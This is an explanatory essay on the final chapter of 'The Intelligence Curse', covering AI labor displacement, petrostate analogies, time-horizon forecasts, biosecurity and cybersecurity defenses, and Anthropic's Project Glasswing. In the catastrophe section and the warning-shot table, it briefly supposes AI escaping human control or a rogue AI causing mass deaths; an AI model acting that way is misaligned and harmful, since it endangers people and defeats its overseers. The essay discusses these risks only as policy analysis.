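# "History Is Yours to Write": the closing chapter of The Intelligence Curse

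## What the chapter says and the scenario it answers

"History Is Yours to Write" is the seventh and last chapter of *The Intelligence Curse* (April 2025), a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine about what happens to ordinary people if AI becomes able to do their work. Drago and Laine wrote in the forum post announcing the series that most of it was new and that they had heavily reworked the rest. Drago also co-founded Workshop Labs, a company with a privacy-preserving approach to AI, according to *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025), a Future of Life Institute podcast episode about the series.

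The chapter is about a page and a half long, and most of the reasoning behind it is in the previous six chapters. Its central claim is that in the best world people are "not subjects, but players". They have some power of their own and do not depend on their rulers' goodwill.

The danger Drago and Laine describe starts with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all economically valuable work at least as well as people. In their scenario, AI works as its makers intend, companies and governments respond to it sensibly, and most people still end up poor or powerless.

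### From a hiring freeze to the intelligence curse

The scenario begins in large white-collar firms, which are shaped like pyramids, with many juniors at the bottom and a few senior people at the top. Every year they hire graduates to replace those who move up or leave. Drago and Laine ask the reader to imagine running one of these firms in 2030, when an AI lab releases a system that does any task 20% faster and 10% better than the firm's juniors. It costs $10,000 a year for each employee's worth of work, a saving of at least 80%. Firms never had to choose between juniors and earlier office technology. A laptop made an analyst more productive, but nobody could give the laptop an instruction in plain English and get the analysis back.

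The Intelligence Curse predicts that AI will replace a company's staff from the bottom up, a process it calls pyramid replacement. In its account, few firms fire everyone at once. Most start by hiring fewer juniors, which saves money without a scandal, and stop entry-level hiring when better systems arrive. Then a recession or a bad quarter gives management an occasion to lay off the bottom layers. Middle managers go next, then senior ones, until only the top executives remain, directing a large number of AI agents. In a final stage, which the paper calls its most speculative, some boards decide that AI runs the company better than the chief executive does. Competition drives every step, because a firm that keeps its people out of kindness has higher costs than a rival that does not.

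*The Intelligence Curse* lists several things that could slow this down, including regulation, unions, skeptical managers and the price of AI. Some senior jobs also depend on prestige and personal relations, and manual work should last until robotics catches up. Its wage forecasts come from other people and are less certain than the surrounding prose suggests. In modeling by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages collapse by default, but in another scenario they fall sharply and later recover because some tasks can't be automated. Matthew Barnett, who is quoted at length, guessed that there was a 1 in 3 chance of wages crashing below subsistence before 2045, and a 2 in 3 chance before 2125.

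Drago and Laine argue that labor-replacing AI, which does most paid tasks better, faster or more cheaply than people, would take away social mobility as well as salaries. Money today is surprisingly bad at buying talent, because rich investors often cannot tell who is gifted, gifted people are rare, and the best of them tend to care more about their discipline than about the offer. An outsider with an idea can therefore still beat an incumbent with a fortune. With labor-replacing AI, anyone with enough money for chips could run as many copies of the star researcher as they like, and a venture fund could launch hundreds of AI-run startups without looking for founders. Capital would then turn directly into results, and people born without it would have no way to improve their position.

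The authors do not expect politics to reduce inequality. They cite *The Great Leveler*, a history that attributes every large reduction in inequality to total war, violent revolution, state collapse or pandemics. Even in their best version of this future, social mobility no longer exists, and a family owes its standing to an uncle who once worked at OpenAI.

The last step concerns powerful actors, the book's term for states, corporations and bureaucracies with enough resources to shape how others live. Drago and Laine think such actors look after ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in taxes and profits, and they can threaten a ruler's hold on power by voting or revolting. A state that lives on taxes gains from schools, roads, fair courts and free speech because these make its citizens more productive. Once the income comes from AI, the first reason is gone, and the resulting loss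 of incentive to invest in people is the intelligence curse.

It also rebuts the common objection that some jobs are safe because everyone will want a human to do them. Parents may well prefer a human teacher. But the state would no longer earn anything by educating their children, and parents without wages could not pay for the school themselves. Consumers would drop out of the economy in much the same way. Companies would trade land, energy, computing power and robots with one another, for whatever purposes their owners have.

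### What the oil states show

No country has yet had an economy of this kind, so the evidence comes from an analogy with the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth, more poverty and worse government than their diversified peers. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has over $24 trillion worth of untapped minerals, but an estimated 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. War and political upheaval account for much of that poverty. Drago and Laine stress that incentives also contribute, since a government that gets its money from natural resources has little reason to develop a population worth taxing.

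The most telling case in The Intelligence Curse is a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, taken from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. The two countries had broadly the same resource income between 1995 and 2014, slightly above $8,000 per head. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and a single autocrat ruled each for the decades that followed. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, against a Middle Eastern average of 32. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell from 263 to 109, still above the sub-Saharan average of 89.

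This supports the book, but with a complication. On the same income, one ruler rapidly expanded public services and the other kept the money for a small entourage, so oil wealth alone does not settle how people fare. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to fear of revolt, arguing that oil-rich autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of one. The second reason for looking after people can therefore survive the loss of the first.

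Drago and Laine doubt that Oman's arrangement would survive AI. A ruler who has bought off the population can always go back to repression, and a state with AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones could detect nearly every threat and defeat any it missed. If they are right, the intelligence curse is worse than the resource curse, because it removes both of a ruler's reasons to provide for the population. Otherwise, a fair number of autocracies might end up looking like Oman.

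Norway did better than either. Its sovereign wealth fund, which invests the country's oil income, holds over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per inhabitant, and Norway ranks second in the world on the Human Development Index. But it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with a competent bureaucracy, little corruption and a watchful press, long before anyone found oil there. A 2019 paper by Masi and Ricciuti, which The Intelligence Curse cites, similarly found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that already had fairly strong democracies did not.

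The book's warning sign, also drawn from the oil states, is the make-up of government revenue. In 2022 the average member of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, got 11.5% of its revenue from corporate taxes. Oil brings in about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, and mining brings in about a third in the Congo. When other governments start to rely on taxes on AI companies as these countries rely on oil and mining, Drago and Laine would conclude that the curse is taking hold.

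Anyone can look this sign up, but it comes late, because income tax shrinks only after people have lost their incomes. Norway is already well past the OECD average, so the figure measures how little a state depends on its people's earnings, not how it treats them.

### Two ways out, and a doubt about one of them

The hopeful part of the book adapts what has helped oil states escape the resource curse. Some, like Norway, had institutions strong enough to keep oil money serving the public. Others diversified their economies, so that the state again depended on many kinds of human work. In the book's plan, good institutions become "democratize", which means tying institutions more closely to citizens. Diversification becomes "diffuse", which means spreading AI to ordinary people so that their work keeps its value. The third part of the plan, "avert", has no counterpart among the oil states.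 The Intelligence Curse adds it because powerful AI in everyone's hands is dangerous, and a catastrophe would give governments a reason to bring all of it under central control.

Drago and Laine name the main weakness themselves. Saudi Arabia and other petrostates are diversifying because the world is nearing peak oil production. AI does not run out, and it keeps improving, so the incentive to diversify "will be far lower once we hit labor-replacing AI". Diversifying is therefore easiest before AGI, while states and companies still need people for their income, which helps explain much of the closing chapter's urgency. Timing is a problem for institutions too. Norway was a democracy before it had oil, and Drago and Laine note that 2024 was the nineteenth year in a row in which freedom declined worldwide.

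The world they hope to reach has four features:

1. People can create economic value for themselves, and can unseat existing elites, well after AGI arrives.
2. Everyone has an unprecedentedly high standard of living, which also keeps money flowing through the human economy.
3. No government, company or small group monopolizes AGI, and so none monopolizes power.
4. Ordinary people control their own future.

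A benevolent dictator could deliver the high standard of living but not the other features, which distinguish a player from a subject.

### The closing chapter's argument

The chapter opens by complaining that governments, economists, colleagues and neighbors are not focused on mass automation, while the richest companies in the world spend hundreds of billions of dollars trying to build AGI. Success might bring "unprecedented abundance", which Drago and Laine call a good thing. It would also take away everyone's main lever of power, the ability to create value in the world. People would then have to trust the politicians, the chief executives and perhaps the AIs that ended up in charge. "Maybe they'll be benevolent," the authors write, but neither history nor incentives give them confidence that the arrangement would be stable.

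Stability matters here. Oman under Sultan Qaboos shows that an unaccountable ruler can do a great deal of good for decades. But his record doesn't predict what a successor will do, and an autocracy gives its subjects no way to hold that successor accountable.

"History Is Yours to Write" argues that people who see all this coming fail to act because of wishful thinking. Some expect to be fine themselves because they have a well-paid job at an AI lab or believe theirs is the one job that needs a human. Others deny what AI can do, writing manifestos about its limits and ignoring the proof to the contrary that soon follows. Still others accept that AI will displace them but assume that things will turn out wonderfully anyway.

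The chapter's only anecdote illustrates this optimism. The authors brought up the intelligence curse, which they had not yet fully worked out, in a conversation with someone well connected in AI. The person agreed that AGI would most likely displace workers, but expected utopia to follow by default: "We'll pursue meaningful goals and write poetry." That reply convinced the authors that they needed to develop the idea. They answer that nobody reaches such a utopia by having faith that someone else will arrange it, and that people who try are "praying to men more ignorant than you". The chapter then gives instructions to people in government, think tanks, AI labs and venture capital, and to the young, and ends with the words "Get to work."

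Drago and Laine make a good case that trust is risky, but that doesn't show that action will work. A reader could accept everything they say about rulers and still think the incentives are too strong for a policy paper or a startup to shift. The book itself gives grounds for that view. If competition defeats a chief executive who would rather keep junior staff, it is hard to see why a lab employee who wants better governance would fare any better.

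*The Intelligence Curse* proposes to get around this through technology. It argues that people can choose which inventions to speed up, and that inventions which keep people useful would change the incentives themselves. The call to action then depends on how well those inventions work. A more modest defense is that if doing nothing will probably end badly, an attempt with poor odds is still worth making, as long as it does not make matters worse.

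### Rich without power

The optimist in the anecdote has a better argument than the chapter suggests. If AI makes the economy many times larger, a tiny share of the output would keep everyone in comfort, and the people in charge could give that share away without noticing the loss. Most people would have no power, but they might still live very well.

Drago and Laine partly grant this point in their fifth chapter. Abundance could soften competition between states and keep people alive and comfortable through much inequality and turmoil. But wealth has not so far made powerful actors content. Geopolitical tension has risen sharply in the richest period in history, which suggests to them that greed and competition have no natural stopping point. They think it is common sense to worry about whether any arrangement that leaves people without power will stay stable in the long run. Even if the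 comfort lasted, they believe much better futures may be available to people who can still influence events. They also argue in an earlier chapter that abundance is still finite, so someone has to decide who gets what.

Among the oil states, Equatorial Guinea had as much money per head as Oman, and its rulers could easily have paid for similar public services, but they did not provide them. Eibl and Hertog attribute such neglect to the low economic return on welfare in a resource economy and to rulers' aversion to the modernization that welfare may bring. An optimist could reply that a ruler whom AI protects from revolt has nothing to fear from healthy, educated subjects and so can be generous. That may be true, but such a ruler also has no need to be generous. The disagreement is about what very rich and very secure people do when nothing obliges them to help others, and a handful of petrostates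 is weak evidence either way.

### Whether anyone is paying attention

The complaint that opens the chapter is less accurate now, at least about neighbors and colleagues. In a September 2026 poll of 2,140 American adults, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, AP-NORC, 2026). Eight in ten wanted the government to make protecting workers a priority, with little difference between the parties.

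Because answers to a single poll can depend heavily on its wording, Max Roser (2026) compared five surveys with random samples in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, written for the website Our World in Data. In all five, more respondents viewed AI negatively than positively. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned, a ratio of more than five to one, up from about two to one in 2021. Roser also cites a September 2026 poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

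The complaint was doubtful even in April 2025. According to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs was 56% that month and 70% by March 2026.

The polls give more support to what the chapter says about people who expect to be fine themselves. In the same March survey, only 30% of employed Americans were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier. Many workers evidently expect the losses to fall on other people. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reported that 27% of workers in a Gallup poll had this concern about technology in general, up seven points in a year. Some of the workers who aren't concerned may be right about their own jobs, since the book predicts that automation will reach different kinds of work at different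 times.

Few Americans seem to believe in utopia by default. In an October 2026 survey of over 7,300 American adults, people expected AI to make the economy grow without adding jobs (Berkowitz, *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*, 2026), which is close to the book's own scenario. Opinion elsewhere is warmer, and in 34 of 37 countries that Gallup polled, more adults felt positive than negative about AI (Chalfant, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, 2026). But people seem able to like AI and still fear for jobs. A Pew survey, also in 37 countries, found that more people expected AI to cause job losses than job growth, and that people were pessimistic about inequality too (Lippert, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, 2026).

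Worrying about jobs or survival is still different from Drago and Laine's worry, which is whether a government that no longer depends on its citizens' earnings would keep serving them. The complaint may well hold on that narrower point. Many Americans would also agree with the part of the complaint about government. In March 2026, 74% told Quinnipiac University that the government was doing too little to regulate AI, and in the AP-NORC poll that Labow described, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well.

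## Keeping people needed in the economy

The "diffuse" part of Drago and Laine's plan is meant to keep states and companies dependent on people's work, and to leave people with an income of their own when that dependence ends. In the first of its two stages, a person working with AI still outperforms AI working alone, and Drago and Laine want to prolong this period. In the second, human labor adds little, and each person lives on the earnings of AI agents that act for them.

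### Tools that need a person

The first stage depends on building AI that makes people's work more valuable (augmentation) rather than AI that replaces them (automation). Hammers and computers do nothing until somebody uses them, and better versions of such tools have often raised wages. AGI, by definition, would be a substitute for people. Drago and Laine concede that fully independent agents may well prevail in the long run, but in April 2025 AI seemed to be especially bad at carrying out long tasks alone. They therefore want developers to split an agent's job into parts, such as setting goals, planning and carrying out the plan, and to build products that leave some of those parts to people.

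On this view, people would be worth including because they know things that aren't in any AI developer's training data. The argument comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that central planners fail because so much useful knowledge is local and unwritten. Drago and Laine named an earlier essay, *The Use of Knowledge in (AGI) Society* (2025), after one of his.

Some support for it comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own maintainers to make some repairs to its software, evidently because the maintainers knew the code. AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. But an employer can let an AI system read the company's files and messages,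 so the advantage lasts only while the important knowledge isn't in them.

Drago and Laine's list of things to build starts with better interfaces. Augmented reality, and perhaps brain-computer interfaces that need no surgery, could let people direct AI faster and more carefully. Easy fine-tuning, or training an existing model a little further on one's own examples, would let a small business add its particular knowledge and taste to a model. People would also need ways to keep their data from the large AI companies or charge for it, and affordable computing to run models privately. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, would hold prices down, although they also carry risks of misuse. Drago and Laine worry about an AI worker that costs around $20,000 a year, because a company would gladly pay that to replace an employee, but few employees could pay it to compete with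 the company.

These tools help in different ways. A better interface increases what a person contributes. Cheap open-weight AI helps small firms compete with large ones, but it is just as good at replacing the small firms' staff.

Drago and Laine also admit that working with AI may favor the very talented. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some top AI researchers already run up computing bills of $23,000 a day on coding agents. Few people do work valuable enough to justify that expense. Drago and Laine reply that a state that needs even a small share of its people will still invest in finding them. That would give the state a reason to keep schools open, but not to look after the adults it didn't select.

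### The most an employer will pay

An invented example shows what the first stage requires. Suppose an AI system working alone earns a firm $100,000 a year after running costs, and the same system directed by a skilled person earns $150,000. The person adds $50,000, so the firm will pay them at most that much. If a new model earns $145,000 alone and the pair still earns $150,000, the maximum wage falls to $5,000, even though the person is as skilled as before.

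The result changes if the new model also improves the pair. If the pair now earned $200,000, the ceiling would rise to $55,000. Augmentation therefore protects wages only when it improves the pair's work more than it improves what the AI can do alone, and most improvements to a model do both. In Drago and Laine's story about junior staff, people in the loop eventually slow the system down and make its results worse, which reduces the ceiling to zero.

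Many economists would object that the example assumes an unlimited supply of AI. If chips are scarce, a system doing bookkeeping can't do something more valuable, and it may be more profitable to leave the bookkeeping to a person who is worse at it. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it could keep people in some kind of work long after AI surpasses them. But competition could still push their wages below what a person can live on, because people have to eat and AI doesn't, as Barnett points out in the passage the book draws on.

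### Agents that belong to people

The second stage relies on user alignment, which means training an AI to follow one person's values, judgment and knowledge rather than a company's policy or a general notion of human values. Each person would have agents like this working in the economy and earning money. The state would tax that money as the person's income rather than tax the agents' activity directly, so its revenue would still come through citizens. Drago and Laine would also ban AI systems from owning assets, holding shares, or serving as company executives or directors. They admit this "sounds silly now", but they want the principle in law before companies are tempted to give AI such roles.

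An agent like this would be useful to its owner, who could trust it to bargain or give advice without favoring the company that made it. The owner would find it harder to earn money from strangers with it. A customer would pay extra for one person's agent only if that person's judgment, taste or private knowledge made the work better. Once these add nothing, the agent is one more copy of a model that anybody can rent, and competition should push its price down to the cost of running it, leaving no profit for the owner.

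Some people would still have an income from owning chips, land or shares, or from controlling data that an AI needed and couldn't legally get elsewhere. All of this is income from property, so at that point the plan does depend on ownership and the law that protects it.

The proposed ban on AI systems becoming owners can't keep people needed in the economy by itself. Five people could own every large company without violating the ban, and a firm that AI runs in practice could comply by appointing a director who signs whatever the system recommends.

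A government could go further and reserve certain work for personal agents, much as cities have limited the number of taxi licenses. Every citizen would then have an income, but customers would pay more for the same work. Drago and Laine instead count on people acquiring wealth while their work is still worth something, so that many own part of the AI economy by the time they stop being useful to it, which would take years of good earnings.

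The property would also be safe only while the state respected it. If the owners contribute nothing to the work, a government could tax the agents directly, or seize them, and lose nothing it needs. Taxing the money as personal income makes citizens taxpayers on paper, but the state still doesn't need them. The second stage is therefore only as secure as the political institutions behind it, and The Intelligence Curse does say that democratic institutions will matter more as human labor loses its value.

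### How long the first stage might last

The second stage depends on how much time people have to prepare for it. Drago and Laine wrote in 2025 that they expected human advantages to last "at least a few years". Their main evidence was AI's time horizon. This is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR estimates it by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, running AI agents on the same tasks, and fitting a curve that relates the agents' success to task length. Drago and Laine calculated that, if METR's trend continued, AI would need almost 7 years to reach a one-month horizon at 80% success, and almost 9 years to reach a one-year horizon.

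The book doesn't include the calculation behind either figure, but both fit a start of 15 minutes in early 2025 and a doubling every 7 months, with a month counted as 720 clock hours. Going from 15 minutes to 720 hours takes 11.5 doublings, or 6.7 years. Reaching a year of 8,760 hours takes 15.1 doublings, or 8.8 years. The starting value is sound. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), an analysis of METR's results, puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, at 15 minutes for 80% success and 59 minutes for 50%. METR's later figures for the same model were about 20 and 55 minutes, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). Starting from 20 minutes would make the dates at most three months earlier.

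But a month-long task should be measured in working hours rather than clock hours, and Kwa and colleagues count a month of work as about 167 hours. The pace has also changed. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Together, these two corrections take almost four years off the estimate.

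| Hours in a month | Doubling time | Wait from March 2025 | One-month horizon at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 720 (clock) | 7 months | 80 months | November 2031 |
| 167 (working) | 7 months | 66 months | September 2030 |
| 167 (working) | 3.6 months | 34 months | January 2028 |

Starting from the present gives a slightly later date. By November 2026, the best public models had reached a time horizon of 27 hours at 50% success. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were 4 to 6 times shorter. If that ratio still holds, the 80% horizon is now between 4 and 7 hours, and a working month is about 18 months away, in the spring of 2028.

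All of these dates are rough. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time barely changed, but that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about four months each way at the current pace. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks, but that difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes. Some of the early growth was therefore easier to achieve than it looked, and a trend that includes it may overestimate how fast horizons grow for longer tasks.

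People who follow these measurements closely have trouble predicting them. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, guessed that the 50% horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called the January forecasts much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the original guess, but METR had added harder tasks by then, so the comparison is loose.

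A bigger problem is that METR's original tasks are tidier than most work, and a computer can score all of them automatically. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer ones for 16 kinds of messiness, such as being novel or needing real-time coordination. The average score was 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score at least 9. Drago and Laine expected AI to take longest to master vague tasks that need a lot of context, and so far they have been right. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kwa and colleagues found that AI was improving about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones, which suggests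 that people's lead on messy tasks is temporary too.

Evidence from inside the AI companies suggests a longer wait. Udinmwen reported that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. That would put their 50% horizon on real work at two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's figure. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google to estimate horizons at 80% success, and its ratios imply only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. It also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. However, that finding covers only four months at one company, and Anthropic, which has published less, may be further ahead.

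The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects a much earlier end. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

Their main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The forecasters' model had given a speed-up this large by November less than a 4% chance. They took this as a reason to shorten their forecasts, but it is also a reason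 to be wary of the model.

Nobody knows which time horizon would make people unnecessary, either. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, that it was unclear whether any finite horizon would amount to full automation of coding, let alone of other jobs. People are still needed in December 2026, so "at least a few years" may turn out to be right, but the seven-year figure no longer supports that estimate. Anyone planning around the first stage should allow for the possibility that it might end in white-collar work before 2030.

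### Who decides which AI gets built

Drago and Laine believe people can extend the first stage through differential technological development, deliberately speeding up some technologies relative to others to steer society. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, promotes a version called d/acc, which favors technologies that defend people and keep power spread out. Drago and Laine apply the idea to jobs. If the best products in a trade need a person to operate them, people in that trade earn money for longer and have more time to acquire skills, data and businesses of their own.

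*The Intelligence Curse* gave the example of Cursor, a coding tool that kept the programmer in charge and was, according to the paper, the fastest-growing AI startup. Cursor showed that customers would pay for augmentation. SpaceX, which also owns the AI developer xAI, has since bought Cursor and by early December 2026 had renamed it Grok Build, as DevOps.com reported in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build* (2026). A startup that was supposed to help spread AI's benefits beyond the big developers now belongs to one of them, though the purchase doesn't show that tools for people fail commercially.

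Drago and Laine also hoped that a shortage of computing power would make it more profitable for AI companies to sell AI for ordinary jobs than to research a complete replacement for people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) counts against this, since the company is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

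The book's own premises raise a deeper difficulty. It predicts that competition will drive companies to lay off workers. The same competition should also hurt a developer that builds tools for workers while its rivals build replacements, because customers will buy whichever does the job for less.

*The future of AI is already written* (2025), an essay by Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate all work, extends this thought to all of history. One of Mechanize's founders is Matthew Barnett, whose wage forecasts Drago and Laine quote. The essay holds that the course of civilization is "predetermined by hard physical constraints" and by economic forces that nobody can avoid. The invention of the telephone offers some support for this view. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876, and the world would surely have had telephones without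 either of them.

Cases like that show that an invention was coming anyway, which Drago and Laine don't deny about AI. They are asking for a few more years in which the best products need people, and the order in which technologies arrive is easier to influence than the final result. Law also partly determines what is profitable. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo argued in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020) that the US taxes labor much more heavily than equipment and software, which encourages firms to automate even where it saves society little or nothing. A government could change those taxes without banning any technology.

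It is less clear that such measures would give people enough time. If better tools kept people useful until AI could handle tasks eight times as long as those that would otherwise have displaced them, the delay would be three doublings of task length. That would take 21 months at the pace the book assumed, but about 11 months at METR's latest estimate. Kwa and colleagues similarly point out that forecasts depend much more on the doubling time than on any fixed head start.

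Slowing AI development would extend the first stage more than most tools could. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Drago and Laine oppose pauses because they fear the authority that would have to enforce one, so they have to rely on products that customers would choose anyway to gain the extra years.

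## Preventing catastrophe and strengthening democracy

Drago and Laine's fear of a powerful central authority is also why their plan about economic power begins with safety. Once AI is widespread, it could escape human control or help a terrorist make a pathogen, and governments might respond to either by seizing control of the technology.

Drago and Laine think this kind of lockdown is the most likely trigger of the curse, because whoever controls AI that does most of the work also controls most of the economy. They cite Robert Higgs's history *Crisis and Leviathan*, which argues that governments gain powers in a crisis and never fully give them up. They also cite the Soviet Union, where a supposedly temporary dictatorship on behalf of the workers gave Stalin a state with no reason to wither away.

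Emergency powers do sometimes lapse. Governments ended wartime rationing and Covid lockdowns partly because voters were tired of them and the economy needed people back at work. Those pressures would be weaker in an economy run by AI, so the fear that emergency powers will become permanent is more plausible there than in earlier emergencies.

### Defenses that don't need central control

The "avert" part of the plan has several layers of defense, any of which may fail, but a threat would have to get past them all. Suppose three layers each stop 90% of attempts to start a pandemic. If their failures are independent, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. But if spreading AI leads to 1,000 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. The defenses therefore have to improve about as fast as the spread of AI adds attackers. They may also fail together if the same AI helps an attacker past all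 three.

The Intelligence Curse proposes to prevent engineered pandemics by starting with suppliers, since an attacker would still need physical materials and laboratory skill. Sellers of dangerous biological materials would verify their customers' identities and track purchases, much as banks do to catch money laundering. Companies that make DNA to order would screen every order. In April 2025, this screening was voluntary and mostly covered known pathogens. The Intelligence Curse also proposes using AI to estimate whether an unfamiliar sequence could cause a pandemic, and monitoring wastewater for any fast-spreading pathogen.

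If an outbreak began anyway, germicidal ultraviolet light in ventilation systems would kill pathogens in the air, much as filtration and chlorination made drinking water safer. Hospitals and ports could also release a haze of triethylene glycol, which the chapter describes as safe to breathe and potentially even more effective. Vaccines would help, but clinical trials limit how soon people can have them. Cleaner air would also reduce ordinary infections, so it would be worth having even if nobody engineered a pandemic.

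The US government has moved some way toward these proposals. *The Intelligence Curse* calls for a ban on gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. In May 2025, a month after the book appeared, an executive order told agencies to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and to strengthen DNA screening. The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, proposed that federally funded institutions buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. This falls short of the book's universal mandate because it leaves out buyers without federal funding.

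The main cybersecurity concern in "History Is Yours to Write" is old code that runs physical infrastructure and belongs to organizations without much technical skill. AI makes such code easier to attack, but it might also make it practical to prove mathematically that a program meets its specification (formal verification). A more ambitious idea, "The Great Refactor", is to have AI rewrite old programs from scratch. AI could also search for flaws, screen incoming messages for fraud, check logs for signs of an intrusion and manage access. Chips would need physical protection, such as tamper-proof enclosures.

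Alignment research would make AI itself less dangerous by getting systems to pursue the goals their creators give them. The authors also endorse AI control.

"History Is Yours to Write" asks governments mainly for crash programs modeled on Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 US program that paid several companies to develop Covid vaccines and ordered doses before the trials finished. Such a program spends public money without putting one agency in charge of the technology. It works best when the buyer can tell whether the product works. A trial can show that a vaccine prevents illness, and a proof can show that code meets its specification, but nobody has an equally good test of whether a powerful AI is aligned.

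### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

AI-assisted defense had a large trial in 2026. In April, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to a model with exceptional hacking ability to help them secure important software. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported that the project had produced 37,966 findings by November 2. Anthropic's public ledger listed 4,866 flaws that the company had reported to the software's maintainers and another 217 that it had marked as fixed.

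The gap between findings and fixes is growing. In the two months before that count, findings rose by 11,813 and fixes by 15, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, chose the less flattering count. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that Anthropic's own dashboard lists 629 flaws for which maintainers have published a fix, whether or not they answered the report. Neither count includes flaws that Glasswing's partners quietly repair in their own products. But 629 is still only about one in eight of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic has reported to maintainers.

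Human checking is the main bottleneck. In October, Anthropic reported in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that people had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws. The company had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them. Poireault reported that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, went through 34 of the reports Anthropic had sent him. He found that 19 described no vulnerability and confirmed six as low severity.

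Large companies have done better. Anthropic reported that one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. These companies employ engineers to fix flaws, while a volunteer maintainer has less time and a water utility with 20-year-old software may have nobody who can do it.

Maintainers will also have to work faster. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the disclosure window for serious flaws from 90 days to 30. The shorter window makes sense if attackers can find the same flaws on their own, but it puts more pressure on maintainers who are already overworked.

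So far the flaws have done little damage. VulnCheck knew of only two that attackers had exploited, out of the 442 published flaws it could credit to Anthropic. The Great Refactor might still work where Glasswing has struggled, since it would replace bad code instead of repairing it one flaw at a time. But people would have to check and install the new programs, and they are already short of time for checking.

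### Which disasters would bring a crackdown

Drago and Laine use "warning shot" to mean an AI-powered disaster that does not threaten humanity's survival but may signal worse to come. They distinguish five kinds and predict how governments would respond to each.

| Warning shot | Predicted response |
|---|---|
| An apparent malfunction that causes limited disruption | No policy change |
| Small-scale disruption by a person using AI | Minimal change, mostly to liability or criminal penalties for misuse |
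| A large catastrophe caused by a rival country's AI, or by a group from that country using AI | Dramatic measures to speed up AI at home |
| A terrorist attack or other large catastrophe by a person using AI | Dramatic centralization, if AI's role is clear |
| A rogue AI that causes mass deaths, or that people catch trying to | Dramatic centralization |

The categories can overlap. If an American terrorist used a Chinese model, the government could treat the attack as a reason to restrict AI or as a reason to race against China. The authors acknowledge that the public might not learn for years whether AI had helped someone engineer a pandemic.

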